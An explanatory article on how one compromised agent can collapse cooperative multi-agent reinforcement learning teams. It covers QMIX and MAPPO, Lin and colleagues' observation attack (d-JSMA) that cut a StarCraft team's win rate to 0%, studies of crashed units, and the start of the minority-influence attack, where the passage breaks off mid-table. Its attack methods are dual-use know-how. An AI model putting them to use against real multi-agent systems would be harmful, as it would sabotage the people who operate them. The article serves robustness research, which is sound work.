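# How one compromised agent collapses cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning teams

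## Cooperative teams trained by reinforcement learning and how one member can be compromised

Reinforcement learning trains software by trial and error. A program, called an agent, acts in an environment, receives a number called the reward, and adjusts its behaviour to increase its total reward over time. Cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning trains several agents at once with one shared reward. Each agent learns a policy, usually a neural network, that chooses its next action based on what it has observed. Sunehag, Lever and colleagues (2017), in *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning*, mention self-driving vehicles, traffic signals and factories as possible applications, though most of the research uses video games and simulated robots.

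Cooperative teams trained by reinforcement learning can perform very well and still depend heavily on each member. In *On the Robustness of Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Lin, Dzeparoska and colleagues (2020) fed false observations to one unit on a StarCraft team, and the team's win rate fell from 98.9% to 0%. This dependence comes partly from how the teams learn.

### Learning from one shared reward

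The standard model of the problem is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. Samvelyan, Rashid and colleagues (2019), in *The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge*, write it as

$$G = \langle S, U, P, r, Z, O, n, \gamma \rangle.$$

At each time step, the environment shared by the $n$ agents is in a state $s \in S$, which no agent sees in full. The observation function $O(s,a)$ gives agent $a$ its own observation $z^a \in Z$, such as the nearby units on a battlefield. Each agent then picks an action $u^a \in U$, and the $n$ actions form the joint action $\mathbf{u}$. The transition function $P(s' \mid s, \mathbf{u})$ gives the probability of each possible next state, and the reward function $r(s, \mathbf{u})$ gives the whole team a single reward. The goal is to maximise the expected value of $\sum_t \gamma^t r_t$, where the discount factor $\gamma$, between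 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Because a single observation shows only part of the state, each agent's policy $\pi^a(u^a \mid \tau^a)$ depends on its history $\tau^a$ of past observations and actions.

The reward $r$ is a function of the joint action. No agent has a reward of its own, and the same action can be excellent or useless depending on what the others do at that moment.

A team can be treated as a single large agent that chooses the joint action, but five agents with ten actions each already have 100,000 joint actions. Sunehag and colleagues found that this approach failed even on simple two-player tasks. One agent learned something useful, and the other stayed "lazy" because its experiments would have spoiled the first one's results. If each agent instead learns by itself, its surroundings keep changing as its teammates learn, and it receives rewards for things it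 did not cause.

Cooperative teams usually combine centralised training with decentralised execution. During training, which mostly happens in a simulator, the algorithm can use the true state and every agent's history. Afterwards, each agent acts only on its own history. This is convenient when communication is poor, but the basic design includes no mechanism for comparing agents with one another during execution.

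VDN, short for value decomposition network, is the simplest of the three algorithms that matter here. Each agent has a network that outputs Q-values, which are estimates of the future reward that follows from taking a given action now. VDN assumes that the team's value is the sum of the individual ones:

$$Q_{tot} = Q_1 + Q_2 + \dots + Q_n,$$

where each $Q_i$ depends only on what agent $i$ itself has observed and done.

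Training compares this sum with the reward the team received and sends the error back through the sum into every agent's network, so no one has to assign credit to each agent by hand. Because the sum is largest when each of its terms is largest, each agent can pick its own highest-valued action without communicating with the others, and together these choices form the joint action with the highest total.

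QMIX, described in *Monotonic Value Function Factorisation for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues, 2020), loosens the assumption by replacing the sum with a small "mixing" network. The network's weights depend on the true state and cannot be negative, which guarantees $\partial Q_{tot} / \partial Q_a \geq 0$ for every agent. Raising one agent's Q-value can then never lower the team's, so the agents' individual best choices still form the best joint choice. The mixing network is needed only during training. A two-agent game shows how QMIX improves on a sum. Suppose the team earns 0 if both choose A, 1 if they differ and 8 if both choose B. No sum fits these numbers, because $0 + 8$ would have to equal $1 + 1$, but QMIX can represent them. If the payoff for two As rises from 0 to 2, QMIX fails too. Each agent's best action is now to match its partner,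 and a monotonic mixture cannot express a best action that depends on what the partner is doing at the same moment.

MAPPO, a multi-agent version of proximal policy optimisation (PPO), adjusts the policy directly and does not use individual Q-values. *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative Multi-Agent Games* (Yu, Velu and colleagues, 2021) showed that it matches or beats QMIX on most benchmarks. A second network estimates how good the current situation is. It is used only in training, so it can take in information that the agents will never see. The difference between MAPPO and QMIX matters slightly to an attacker, because a QMIX agent contains a ranking of its actions from best to worst, while a MAPPO agent provides only the probability of choosing each one.

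A more important common practice is to have all agents of a team share one set of network weights, as in the StarCraft experiments of Samvelyan and colleagues and of Yu and colleagues. An attacker who copies the weights from one agent then also has the weights of all the others.

### StarCraft battles and particle tasks

SMAC, the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, is a set of small battles from the strategy game StarCraft II, without base building or resource gathering. Each agent controls one unit and sees only what lies within a distance of nine. For each friend or enemy in that range, it observes the distance, relative position, health, shield and type. It can move in four directions, stop, or attack an enemy within a distance of six. The enemy army follows the game's built-in script. The team wins if it kills every enemy before time runs out and otherwise loses.

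Map names list the units. In 2s3z, each side has two Stalkers, which shoot, and three Zealots, which fight at close range. In 1c3s5z, each side has one Colossus, three Stalkers and five Zealots, and in 8m, each has eight Marines. When the armies differ, the name usually gives both, as in 5m_vs_6m.

The team earns points for the damage it deals, plus 10 for each kill and 200 for winning, and the benchmark scales the reward so that the maximum total is about 20. A team can therefore lose every game and still earn a fair share of the 20, so the effect of the same attack can look rather different when measured by win rate than by reward.

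The table gives some clean win rates, meaning the share of games a team wins when nobody attacks it. Both groups played 32 test games at a time (so 96.9% is 31 out of 32) and report medians. Yu and colleagues retuned QMIX, and the MAPPO column shows the better of their two variants.

| Map | Team against enemy | VDN, Samvelyan and colleagues | QMIX, Samvelyan and colleagues | QMIX, Yu and colleagues | MAPPO, Yu and colleagues |
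|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2s3z | 5 against 5 | 97% | 99% | 95.3% | 100% |
| 1c3s5z | 9 against 9 | 91% | 97% | 96.1% | 100% |
| 8m | 8 against 8 | – | – | 97.7% | 100% |
| 8m_vs_9m | 8 against 9 | – | – | 92.2% | 96.9% |
| 5m_vs_6m | 5 against 6 | 70% | 70% | 75.8% | 89.1% |
| MMM2 | 10 against 12 | 1% | 69% | 87.5% | 90.6% |

Attack experiments need a team that wins almost always to begin with, which makes the easier maps popular.

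*SMACv2* (2022) reports that policies given only the agent's number and the current time step do well on a range of SMAC maps. A team can win on those maps by playing out a memorised sequence of actions, so a high clean win rate is weak evidence that the agents can cope with anything unexpected. *StarCraft+* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) still describes SMAC as the widely used benchmark, but proposes replacing its scripted opponents with learned ones.

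Many attack papers also use particle tasks, in which the agents are dots moving on a plane. These tasks usually go back to *Multi-Agent Actor-Critic for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments* (Lowe, Wu and colleagues, 2017). *Learning Task Embeddings for Teamwork Adaptation in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes one called cooperative navigation, in which three agents have 25 steps to reach three landmarks. Their shared reward falls with each landmark's distance from its nearest agent and with every collision.

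### What an attacker can change and know

Neural networks have a flaw that researchers first studied in image recognition. An adversarial example is an input that somebody has altered slightly, on purpose, so that the network gets it wrong. If $F$ is the network, $x$ the original input and $y$ the right answer, the attacker looks for an $x_{adv}$ with

$$F(x_{adv}) \neq y \quad \text{and} \quad \lVert x - x_{adv} \rVert \leq \epsilon.$$

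*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) introduced the fast gradient sign method, which works out whether raising or lowering each number in the input increases the network's error, then moves every number by $\epsilon$ in that direction. One image classifier got 89.4% of the altered pictures wrong, with an average confidence of 97.6%. Later methods take many small steps instead of one. *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* (2017) applied the idea to reinforcement learning agents that play Atari games.

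The limit $\epsilon$ is the perturbation budget, and its meaning depends on how one measures the change. Under the common $L_\infty$ measure, each number in the observation may change by at most $\epsilon$. SMAC scales each feature by its maximum, so a budget of 0.1 would let an attacker misreport a unit's health by a tenth of full health. Other papers limit the sum of all changes, so their budgets are not interchangeable with $L_\infty$ budgets. A budget is necessary because without one an attacker can often pick whichever observation produces the action it wants.

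An observation attack changes what an agent perceives without changing the environment itself. The agent's own policy picks a bad action based on the false observation, and the environment moves on from its true state. An action attack replaces the agent's action directly. In *Wolfpack Adversarial Attack for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) define it with a counter of remaining interventions, which drops by one at each attacked step until it reaches zero. An attacker with no such limit controls the agent completely and can install a policy of its own. Given equal knowledge, full control is at least as powerful as any observation attack on the same agent, since a false observation can hurt the team only through the agent's actions.

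Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows about the policy. Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2025), in *Constrained Black-Box Attacks Against Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, call an attack white-box if the attacker has the policy's architecture and weights, and black-box if it has neither. An attacker with the weights can compute the gradients that the fast gradient sign method needs. An attacker without them usually trains a copy of the policy, either from scratch or by imitating recorded behaviour, because inputs that fool the copy often fool the original too.

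Attackers described as "black-box" differ in what they can access. *Adversarial Attack on Black-Box Multi-Agent by Adaptive Perturbation* (2025) gives the attacker only the team's observations and actions. Andam and colleagues also study an attacker that adds its perturbations without being able to read the observations. Li, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Attacking Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning by Adversarial Minority Influence*, use the same label for an attacker that never sees the other agents' weights but does see the true state of the game and a reward while learning to attack. All of these attacks, unlike those that corrupt the training itself, happen after the team's training has ended.

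The word "victim" means different things in different papers. Lin and colleagues use it for the agent whose observations the attacker alters, while Li and colleagues use it for the teammates that the attacker's agent misleads. Results for "the victim" can therefore describe the compromised agent in one paper and its teammates in another. Zhu, Jiang and Kong (2026), in *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, use the much clearer terms "compromised" and "benign" agents. "Compromised agent" and "teammates" make the same distinction.

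### Turning the team's own training method against it

An attacker has to find the behaviour that would hurt the team most. There are too many possible sequences of actions to try them all, and the worst action at one moment may not be the one that loses the game. Most attacks on cooperative teams solve this problem with the same step.

Let agent $i$ be the compromised one and suppose that the teammates' policies no longer change. The teammates still react to events, but they do so by a fixed rule, just as the scripted enemy does. From the compromised agent's position they are part of the environment. Write $\mathbf{u}^{-i}$ for the teammates' actions and average over them:

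$$\tilde{P}(s' \mid s, u^i) = \sum_{\mathbf{u}^{-i}} \Big( \prod_{j \neq i} \pi^j(u^j \mid \tau^j) \Big)\, P(s' \mid s, u^i, \mathbf{u}^{-i}),$$

$$\tilde{r}(s, u^i) = - \sum_{\mathbf{u}^{-i}} \Big( \prod_{j \neq i} \pi^j(u^j \mid \tau^j) \Big)\, r(s, u^i, \mathbf{u}^{-i}).$$

Strictly speaking, the state of this new problem has to include the teammates' histories $\tau^j$, because their policies use them. Only one agent is left in these equations, and its reward is the negative of the team's, so maximising $\sum_t \gamma^t \tilde{r}_t$ minimises the team's total discounted reward. This is an ordinary single-agent reinforcement learning problem, so standard algorithms apply. Lin and colleagues set up their StarCraft attack this way.

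The attacker does not have to know $\tilde{P}$ or the policies inside it. It can use reinforcement learning, playing many games against the frozen teammates and learning from the results. But it needs somewhere to practise, which in most of these experiments is a simulator.

Observation attacks can be framed the same way, except that the compromised agent's own policy also becomes part of the environment. The attacker's action is then the false observation, as *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021) explains. The paper rightly puts "optimal" in quotation marks when the attacker is a neural network, because a worst possible attack on a frozen policy exists in theory but training only approximates it. The damage in any experiment is therefore a lower bound on what the worst attack could do.

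The derivation above assumes that the teammates stay frozen. It would no longer hold if they kept learning, because their behaviour would change. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) defend this assumption in *Adversarial Policies*, arguing that operators of safety-critical systems normally test a model and then freeze it so that further training cannot introduce new faults. They used the same reduction in two-player contests between simulated robots. In one contest, a humanoid has to run past a blocker. A blocker trained against the frozen runner fell to the ground and never got up, yet it won 86% of the time, compared with 47% for a normal blocker. Across their games, the attackers needed less than 3% as much training as the policies they beat.

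Gleave and colleagues chose competitive games because even the optimal policy may be exploitable in a collaborative task.

Suppose three agents each pick a target, A or B, and the team earns 10 only when all three agree. In training, all three learned to pick A, and the two teammates' policies are now fixed, so they keep picking A. If the compromised agent picks A, the team gets 10 and the attacker gets −10. If it picks B, both get 0. The attacker's learning algorithm will settle on B almost at once, reducing the team's reward from 10 to 0. The teammates' choice of A was still right given everything they had learned.

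If only two agents need to agree, the teammates' shared choice of A earns the team 10 whatever the third agent does, so the attack has no effect. With only two targets, the team can't fail, because at least two of the three agents always choose the same one. Adding a third target, C, makes failure possible, but the attacker still can't cause it while both teammates choose A. The attacker is equally capable in both versions, but this version depends less on every member.

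Spare capacity can disappear, however, if teammates react to one another. Consider a game of several rounds with the same three targets, where two agents on the same target are still enough. One teammate always picks A. The other starts with A and then copies the third agent's pick from the previous round, which is harmless as long as everyone picks A. The compromised agent opens with B, which doesn't lower the reward yet because both teammates are still on A. In the second round, the copying teammate moves to B and the compromised agent moves to C, so the picks are A, B and C and the reward is 0. The compromised agent can keep the reward at 0 by alternating between B and C. An attacker that considered only the current round would have no reason to open with B, which is why these attacks use reinforcement learning instead of picking the most damaging action each round.

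Some real benchmark tasks are close to the strict version. In one foraging game that Andam and colleagues use, the agents can collect food only if all of them act on it simultaneously. StarCraft battles are harder to classify. A compromised unit can attack only enemies, so the most it can do directly is waste its own strength. Win rates when no unit is compromised give a rough idea of how much that should matter. Teams trained with one Marine fewer than the enemy still won 92.2% (QMIX) or 96.9% (MAPPO) of their games at eight against nine, and 75.8% or 89.1% at five against six. The comparison is loose, since those teams had practised for the imbalance. But a fall to zero is far more than one missing unit seems to explain. The rest presumably comes from teammates that had never learned to fight without that unit, or from what its behaviour leads them to do.

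## False observations fed to one StarCraft unit

Lin and colleagues were the first to study a cooperative team with one compromised member. They trained a QMIX team on the SMAC map 2s3z, where two Stalkers and three Zealots fight an identical army, and then altered one Stalker's observations during test games. The team lost every game, even though the other four units received accurate observations and all five kept their learned policies.

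Lin and colleagues published their paper in March 2020. In May, Phan, Gabor and colleagues (2020) presented parallel work on a simulated production plant in *Learning and Testing Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems*. They trained functional agents alongside faulty or malicious ones so that the functional agents would learn not to trust their teammates blindly. Lin and colleagues wanted to know how much damage an attacker could do to a team without such training.

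### Why attacks on image classifiers do not carry over

An attack on an image classifier succeeds as soon as the label is wrong, but a wrong action in a team game can be harmless. If a Stalker fires at the Zealot next to the one it should have targeted, its team may win just as easily. The attacker therefore has to pick a specific harmful action and steer the agent towards it, which researchers call a targeted attack.

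In QMIX, the attacker could pick that action by choosing the one with the agent's lowest Q-value. But an agent's Q-values only rank its actions and don't measure how much the team loses when the agent takes a worse one. That loss depends on the mixing network, which may give the agent a lot of weight in one state and almost none in another.

Using the team value $Q_{tot}$ instead causes a different problem. QMIX trains it to satisfy

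$$Q_{tot}(\boldsymbol{\tau}, \mathbf{u}) \approx \mathbb{E}\Big[\, r + \gamma \max_{\mathbf{u}'} Q_{tot}(\boldsymbol{\tau}', \mathbf{u}') \Big],$$

and the maximum on the right assumes that every agent will play its best from the next step onwards. That is false for a team under attack, since the attacker will interfere again at the next step.

In a made-up example, the team expects to earn 15 more points. A wasted shot loses 1 point regardless of what follows. Stepping away from the group loses nothing if the Stalker turns back at once, but 5 points if it keeps walking. $Q_{tot}$ is 14 for the wasted shot and 15 for stepping away, so an attacker that relies on $Q_{tot}$ picks the wasted shot. But the attacker also controls the next step and can make the Stalker keep walking, so stepping away is more damaging.

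The attacker can't get around this by computing how the final reward changes with each number in the observation. An agent picks the action with the highest Q-value, so its choice jumps between actions instead of changing smoothly. The game engine that turns actions into rewards provides no gradients either.

The observation is also small. A Stalker's policy on 2s3z receives only 96 numbers, while a small black-and-white image of a handwritten digit has 784 pixels. Attacks like the fast gradient sign method work better on large inputs because they change every number slightly and the effects add up. For a linear model with $n$ inputs and weights of average size $m$, changing every input by $\epsilon$ in the worst direction shifts the output by $\epsilon m n$. With 96 inputs instead of 784 and weights of the same size, the same $\epsilon$ has about an eighth of the effect. Neural networks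 are not linear, but an attacker should still expect to make larger changes to individual features when the observation is small.

### Learning which actions hurt the team

Lin and colleagues first trained a separate policy to choose the Stalker action that would hurt the team most. Then, at each moment of a test game, they looked for a false observation that would make the Stalker's own policy choose that action.

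*Byzantine Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning as a Bayesian Game* (2023) gives some experimental support for treating observation attacks as a form of action attack. Its method trains teams to cope with teammates whose actions an attacker controls, and those teams also held up against altered observations, which were absent from their training.

For the first step, Lin and colleagues used the reduction to a single-agent problem, with the four teammates frozen. If the attacker learns by Q-learning, for instance, training reduces the squared error

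$$\Big(-r + \gamma \max_{u'} Q_{adv}(\tau', u') - Q_{adv}(\tau, u)\Big)^2,$$

where $u$ is the Stalker's action alone and $Q_{adv}$ is the attacker's own estimate. The maximum now runs over what the attacker can make the Stalker do next. In the invented example, an attacker trained this way would learn to value stepping away, because its estimates assume that the attack will continue.

Lin and colleagues call the two versions of the policy OW and OWR. OW is the plain version. OWR adds a regularisation term to the loss, which makes training give up some of the main objective in return for another property of the learned policy.

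### Finding an observation that produces the chosen action

The second step builds on the Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA), which *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (2015) introduced for images. JSMA makes large changes to only a few features.

Let $Q_t$ be the Q-value of the action that the attacker wants, and let $x_i$ be one feature of the observation. The attacker computes two numbers for each feature:

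$$\alpha_i = \frac{\partial Q_t}{\partial x_i}, \qquad \beta_i = \sum_{j \neq t} \frac{\partial Q_j}{\partial x_i}.$$

$\alpha_i$ is how much raising feature $i$ affects the wanted action, and $\beta_i$ is its summed effect on all the other actions. The basic rule considers only features for which $\alpha_i$ is not negative and $\beta_i$ is not positive, and changes the one with the highest score $\alpha_i |\beta_i|$. A mirror-image rule finds features to lower. Computing these derivatives requires the weights of the Stalker's network, so this step is a white-box attack on the compromised agent.

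Few features may pass this test. Suppose that raising feature $i$ changes the wanted action's Q-value at a rate of +0.5 and the sum of the others at +0.3, while raising feature $j$ changes them at −0.1 and −0.6. Feature $i$ fails because it helps the other actions too, and $j$ fails because it hurts the wanted one. Raising both together gives

$$\alpha = 0.5 - 0.1 = +0.4, \qquad \beta = 0.3 - 0.6 = -0.3,$$

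so the pair passes, with a score of $0.4 \times 0.3 = 0.12$. This is why JSMA searches over pairs of features. With 96 features there are only 4,560 pairs to compare, against 306,936 for an image of 784 pixels.

*Maximal Jacobian-based Saliency Map Attack* (2018) calls the single-feature test "overly strict", and the same numbers show why. If the Stalker had only one other action, raising $i$ alone would narrow the gap between the two actions at a rate of $0.5 - 0.3 = 0.2$, and raising $j$ alone would narrow it at a rate of $-0.1 + 0.6 = 0.5$. The test rejects both changes even though each would help. Raising $i$ and $j$ together would narrow the gap at a rate of 0.7.

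After each change, the attacker recomputes the derivatives and picks a pair again, stopping when the wanted action has the highest Q-value or the perturbation budget runs out. If the wanted action starts 0.5 behind and the derivatives stay the same, changing both features in the pair by 0.1 per round closes the gap by 0.07 each time. The attack then takes eight rounds and moves each feature 0.8 away from its true value. With more than two actions, the sum of the other Q-values can fall while the highest of them rises, so changing a pair with a good score does not always narrow the gap.

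Plain JSMA changes features in pairs by a fixed step. Lin and colleagues' variant, d-JSMA, also changes features in pairs but without a fixed step size, which made a large difference.

### What happened to the win rate and the reward

These are the win rates that Lin and colleagues measured on 2s3z:

| What happens to the Stalker | Team's win rate |
|---|---|
| No attack | 98.9% or 99.8% |
| False observations, JSMA with fixed steps of 0.1, OWR policy | 81% |
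| Random actions | 3.4% |
| False observations, strongest attack | 0% |

The clean win rate is 98.9% in the paper's abstract and 99.8% in one of its tables, a difference too small to affect any conclusion. *Towards Comprehensive Testing on the Robustness of Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning (2022)* reports a similar collapse on the same map, where a different attack on QMIX's observations reduced the win rate to 9.38%.

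The team's average reward fell from 20 to about 9.4, a much smaller drop than in the win rate. SMAC's reward formula explains most of the difference. A Stalker in StarCraft II has 80 points of health and 80 of shield, and a Zealot has 100 and 50, so the enemy's two Stalkers and three Zealots can absorb 770 points of damage before any shields regenerate. Adding 10 for each of the five kills and 200 for the win gives 1,020 points, which SMAC scales down to 20. The win is worth only about 3.9 of those 20 points, and damage and kills account for the other 16 or so. The attacked team's 9.4 is 58% of that 16, so it was still dealing damage equal to roughly half of the enemy's health and shields, or somewhat more, before it lost.

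The false observations differed greatly from the real ones. Lin and colleagues measured the change as an $L_1$ distance, which adds up how far each feature has moved, and found an average of 8.33. On SMAC's scaled features, this equals moving eight of them all the way from 0 to 1 and a ninth a third of the way, or changing all 96 by just under 0.09 each, which would fit within an $L_\infty$ budget of 0.1. The two would look very different to anyone checking the observations for errors. JSMA makes large changes to a few features, as in the first case. A Stalker might suddenly perceive a healthy enemy as nearly dead, or one at the edge of its view as standing right beside it.

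When Lin and colleagues used the OWR policy with plain JSMA and fixed steps of 0.1, the team still won 81% of its games. This attacker had a trained plan but only weak influence over the Stalker's actions. The team lost nearly every game when the attacker had complete control of the Stalker and chose its actions at random. The attack's success therefore depended far more on whether the attacker could make the Stalker act on false information than on choosing the most harmful action.

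### A Stalker acting at random does almost as much damage

When the same Stalker acts at random, the team's win rate falls by 95.5 percentage points, to 3.4%. The full attack lowers it by 98.9 points, so optimising the attack adds only 3.4. Most of the collapse comes from losing a fighter that the team needed, and very little comes from how the attacker made it act.

The win rate can't fall below zero, so it poorly measures how much worse than random the learned policy was. On a map where the team could still win with one unit acting randomly, the learned policy might lower the win rate much more than random actions do. The result on 2s3z gives little evidence either way.

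Under SMAC's rules, a Stalker that acts randomly is close to useless. Units can see farther than they can fire, so they have to approach enemies before they can attack. When no enemy is in range, the Stalker can only stop or move, and random moves tend to cancel out, so it will stay near its starting point while its teammates advance. Samvelyan and colleagues also switched off the automatic return fire that StarCraft units normally have, so a unit under attack shoots back only if its policy selects an attack. Even with all five enemies in range, only five of the Stalker's ten possible actions would be attacks, each on a different enemy.

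That wastes much of the team's strength. A scripted rule, in which the whole team attacks the nearest enemy until it dies and then moves on to the next, wins 90% of games on 2s3z. Winning on this map takes little finesse, but it does seem to take the whole team's combined fire, and a Stalker is one of only two units that can shoot from a distance.

The missing firepower alone probably doesn't explain a win rate of 3.4%. Under Lanchester's square law, a simple model of combat from 1916, an army's strength is proportional to the square of its size when every unit can fire at every enemy. By this rule, four units have 64% of the strength of five, and five units have 69% of the strength of six. Despite that similar handicap, QMIX teams that train with five Marines against six (5m_vs_6m) win most of their games. The comparison is rough, partly because Zealots have to be next to an enemy to hit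 it. But the 2s3z team had not trained with its handicap, so the random Stalker probably both weakened the team and left it using tactics suited to full strength.

*Model and Method* makes a related criticism of all attacks that begin after training. They may exaggerate the damage, because the team never had a chance to anticipate an attacker. This is a fair objection to using them to measure how robust a cooperative team could become, but it matters less for studying how teams behave after the usual training, which assumes that every member works.

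The random baseline also weakens the case for training an adversarial policy, the most demanding part of the attack. Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2022), in *Attacking c-MARL More Effectively*, call this training impractical because it takes many samples and the attacker has to collect games that go badly for the team. On 2s3z, it improved the attack by at most 3.4 percentage points over random actions. An attacker who can only alter observations still needs something like d-JSMA, though, because feeding an agent random numbers doesn't necessarily make it act randomly. It may respond to most of them with the same action.

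Pham and colleagues also note that Lin and colleagues attacked one fixed agent and tested only on SMAC, where agents choose from a short list of actions. The original experiment shows only what happens to one evenly matched team when one of its two Stalkers fails, but later researchers re-ran the attack on other maps.

### Units that fail without an attacker

If most of the damage comes from losing a unit, an accident should be about as bad as an attack. *Coach-Assisted Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Framework for Unexpected Crashed Agents* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) tested this with units that break down by accident. At the start of each StarCraft game, every unit had the same independent chance of crashing, and a crashed unit acted at random until the game ended. The researchers tested QMIX teams at crash rates of 1%, 5% and 10%, training five teams per condition and playing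 128 test games with each.

The map 3s5z, a larger version of 2s3z, pits three Stalkers and five Zealots against an identical army. With eight units and a crash rate of 10%, the chance that nobody crashes is $0.9^8$, or 43.0%, and the team won 43.6% of its games. At a crash rate of 5%, the chance that nobody crashes is 66.3%, and the team won 64.8%. These figures are so close that the team must have lost most games in which any unit crashed. If it won 90% of its crash-free games, then at the 10% rate it won only about 9% of the others. Some of those games had two or more crashed units, so the 9% figure slightly overstates the harm from a single crash. The match is also partly luck, because results varied widely between training runs, with a standard deviation of 11.3 points.

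Zhao and colleagues also designed two maps on which the team is stronger than it needs to be to win: eight Marines against five Zealots (8m_vs_5z), and eight Stalkers against three Stalkers and five Zealots (8s_vs_3s5z). The table gives win rates at a crash rate of 10%. The last column is for teams that trained with crashed units, under a scheme that raised the crash rate when the team did well and lowered it when it did not.

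| Map | Chance that no unit crashes | Standard QMIX | QMIX trained with crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3s5z | 43.0% | 43.6% | 51.7% |
| 3s_vs_5z | 72.9% | 56.9% | 79.2% |
| 8m_vs_5z | 43.0% | 71.6% | 81.1% |
| 8s_vs_3s5z | 43.0% | 68.6% | 71.3% |

Standard QMIX won 71.6% of all games on 8m_vs_5z. Only 43.0% of games had no crash, so at least 28.6 percentage points of the wins came from the 57.0% of games with at least one. The team therefore won at least half of the games with a crash. The same calculation gives at least 45% on 8s_vs_3s5z. The training algorithm, number of units and crash rate are the same as on 3s5z, and the main difference is that these teams had units to spare.

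Training with crashes helped on every map, but only modestly on 3s5z, where even teams trained this way won barely half their games. This fits the view that the missing strength is the main problem, and it goes against the more hopeful comparison with 5m_vs_6m. However, the two maps are not equally demanding, because a team on 5m_vs_6m always has the same five units, while a team on 3s5z has to work out which of its members, if any, has failed. The large gain on 3s_vs_5z, where three Stalkers face five Zealots, is partly misleading. Training with crashes raised the win rate there from 67.0% to 88.6% even at a crash rate of 1%, when 97% of games have no crash, so most of that improvement must come from better play in general.

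A team can also fail when the remaining agent is strong enough to finish the task alone. Zhao and colleagues built a small grid world in which two agents have 20 steps to touch two buttons. Under QMIX, each agent learned to go to the button nearer to it. When one agent stood still for the whole game, the other touched its own button and then wandered aimlessly, although it could have touched the second one too. Each agent observed only its own location, so the working agent could not tell that its partner was broken. The team failed only because of what it had learned, and an agent trained with crashes did touch both buttons.

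In one StarCraft game that Zhao and colleagues describe, a crashed Marine moved at random and a working Marine near it also stopped acting sensibly, apparently because it had never seen a teammate behave that way. On the map 8s_vs_3s5z, the Stalkers had learned just to keep attacking, because that was enough to win with a full team. After a crash, they would have needed to split up, with some drawing the Zealots away while the others shot the enemy Stalkers, but they had never had any reason to learn this.

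Recent work on shorter malfunctions suggests that team size also matters. Mguni, Sun and colleagues (2025) argue in *Learning Robust Multi-Agent Policies via Selective Adversarial Fault Induction* that the failure of one agent harms small teams disproportionately. In their QMIX experiments on StarCraft maps, there was a 20% chance at each time step that one randomly chosen unit would malfunction. They compared ordinary training with a method that learns when and where a malfunction would do the most harm and trains the team for those moments. Their method raised the average reward by 114.9% for three Marines, 24.8% on 2s3z and 9.3% for eight Marines.

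The trend would fit with small teams having less redundancy. But some of it follows from the set-up, because one malfunction per step spoils a third of the actions of a three-unit team and only an eighth of those of an eight-unit team. Practising for failures improved the teams, but their rewards were low throughout. On 2s3z, the method raised the average from 4.87 to 6.08.

### What the compromised Stalker did

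Lin and colleagues also report that the Stalker under attack often hid from the fight or arrived late, and sometimes lured its allies. These behaviors emerged because the adversarial policy received a higher reward when the team did worse, not because the attacker specified them.

Hiding and arriving late fit the finding that random actions are nearly as harmful. A Stalker that hides, arrives late, or moves randomly near its starting point adds no firepower to the battle when it is needed. Arriving late may be worse than never arriving, because the enemy can then destroy the team in two parts. If the Stalker stays hidden and the enemy doesn't find it before the time limit, the team still loses, because running out of time counts as a defeat.

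The teammates can do little about a Stalker that hides. To a SMAC agent, a teammate beyond its sight range looks the same as a dead one. The team has experience with dead teammates from training, but units normally die after they have fought for a while and damaged the enemy. In training on 2s3z, four units never face an undamaged army of five at the start of a battle.

Luring, by contrast, exploits the teammates' own reactions. Each agent observes the relative position of every friend in view, and in training it usually helped to stay close to the others and attack together. A unit with this habit may follow the Stalker away from the fight or into a bad position. The team then loses the strength of two units although the attacker controls only one. A random or broken unit could cause this only by accident, so luring is the best sign in these games that a deliberate attack can do something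 a breakdown cannot. The win rate on 2s3z could hardly show the difference, because the team was already losing almost every game without luring. Li and colleagues later designed an attack based on misleading the teammates.

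## A teammate under the attacker's control that misleads the others

On 2s3z, the compromised Stalker lured its allies only because doing so happened to reduce the team's reward. Li and colleagues designed an attack, Adversarial Minority Influence (AMI), that gives the compromised agent an extra reward for changing what its teammates do. They first posted the paper in 2023 and published it in *Neural Networks* in November 2025. The attack is named after minority influence, the social psychology term for a persistent minority winning a majority over to its view.

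The method builds on two-player games studied by Gleave and colleagues, in which a blocker lying on the ground usually beat the runner. When they hid the blocker's movements from the runner, the same runner won 99% of its games, so the blocker had been winning because of what the runner saw, not because it was in the way.

AMI is an action attack. The attacker controls one agent for the whole game and can make it take any action the rules allow, but it can affect what the teammates observe only through actions they can see. Zhu and colleagues, whose own attack only alters observations within a fixed budget, point out that AMI needs direct control of an agent. Li and colleagues suggest that an attacker could get this control by joining openly, as the owner of one self-driving car among many could, or by hijacking one drone in a swarm. The attacker can't choose which agent it gets or switch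 to another during a game. The attack is black-box, and the attacker needs the true state only during training. During the attack, the compromised agent acts only on its own observations.

### Measuring influence on a teammate

To reward influence, the attacker has to measure it. Mutual information is a common choice in research on cooperative agents. Here it measures how much the compromised agent's action $u^i_t$ reveals about what teammate $j$ will do at the next step:

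$$I = H(u^j_{t+1} \mid s_t, \mathbf{u}^{-i}_t) - H(u^j_{t+1} \mid s_t, \mathbf{u}^{-i}_t, u^i_t).$$

$H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. It is 0 bits if the teammate is certain to take one particular action, and 1 bit if it is equally likely to take either of two. The formula starts with the overall uncertainty about the teammate's next action, which Li and colleagues call minority influence. It then subtracts the uncertainty that remains once the compromised agent's latest action is known, which they call majority influence.

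The subtraction is a problem for an attacker. Suppose a teammate always attacks after the compromised agent advances and always retreats after the compromised agent retreats. If the compromised agent walks in circles, which it never did in training, the teammate attacks or retreats with equal probability.

| What the compromised agent does | Overall uncertainty | Remaining uncertainty | Mutual information |
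|---|---|---|---|
| Always advances | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits |
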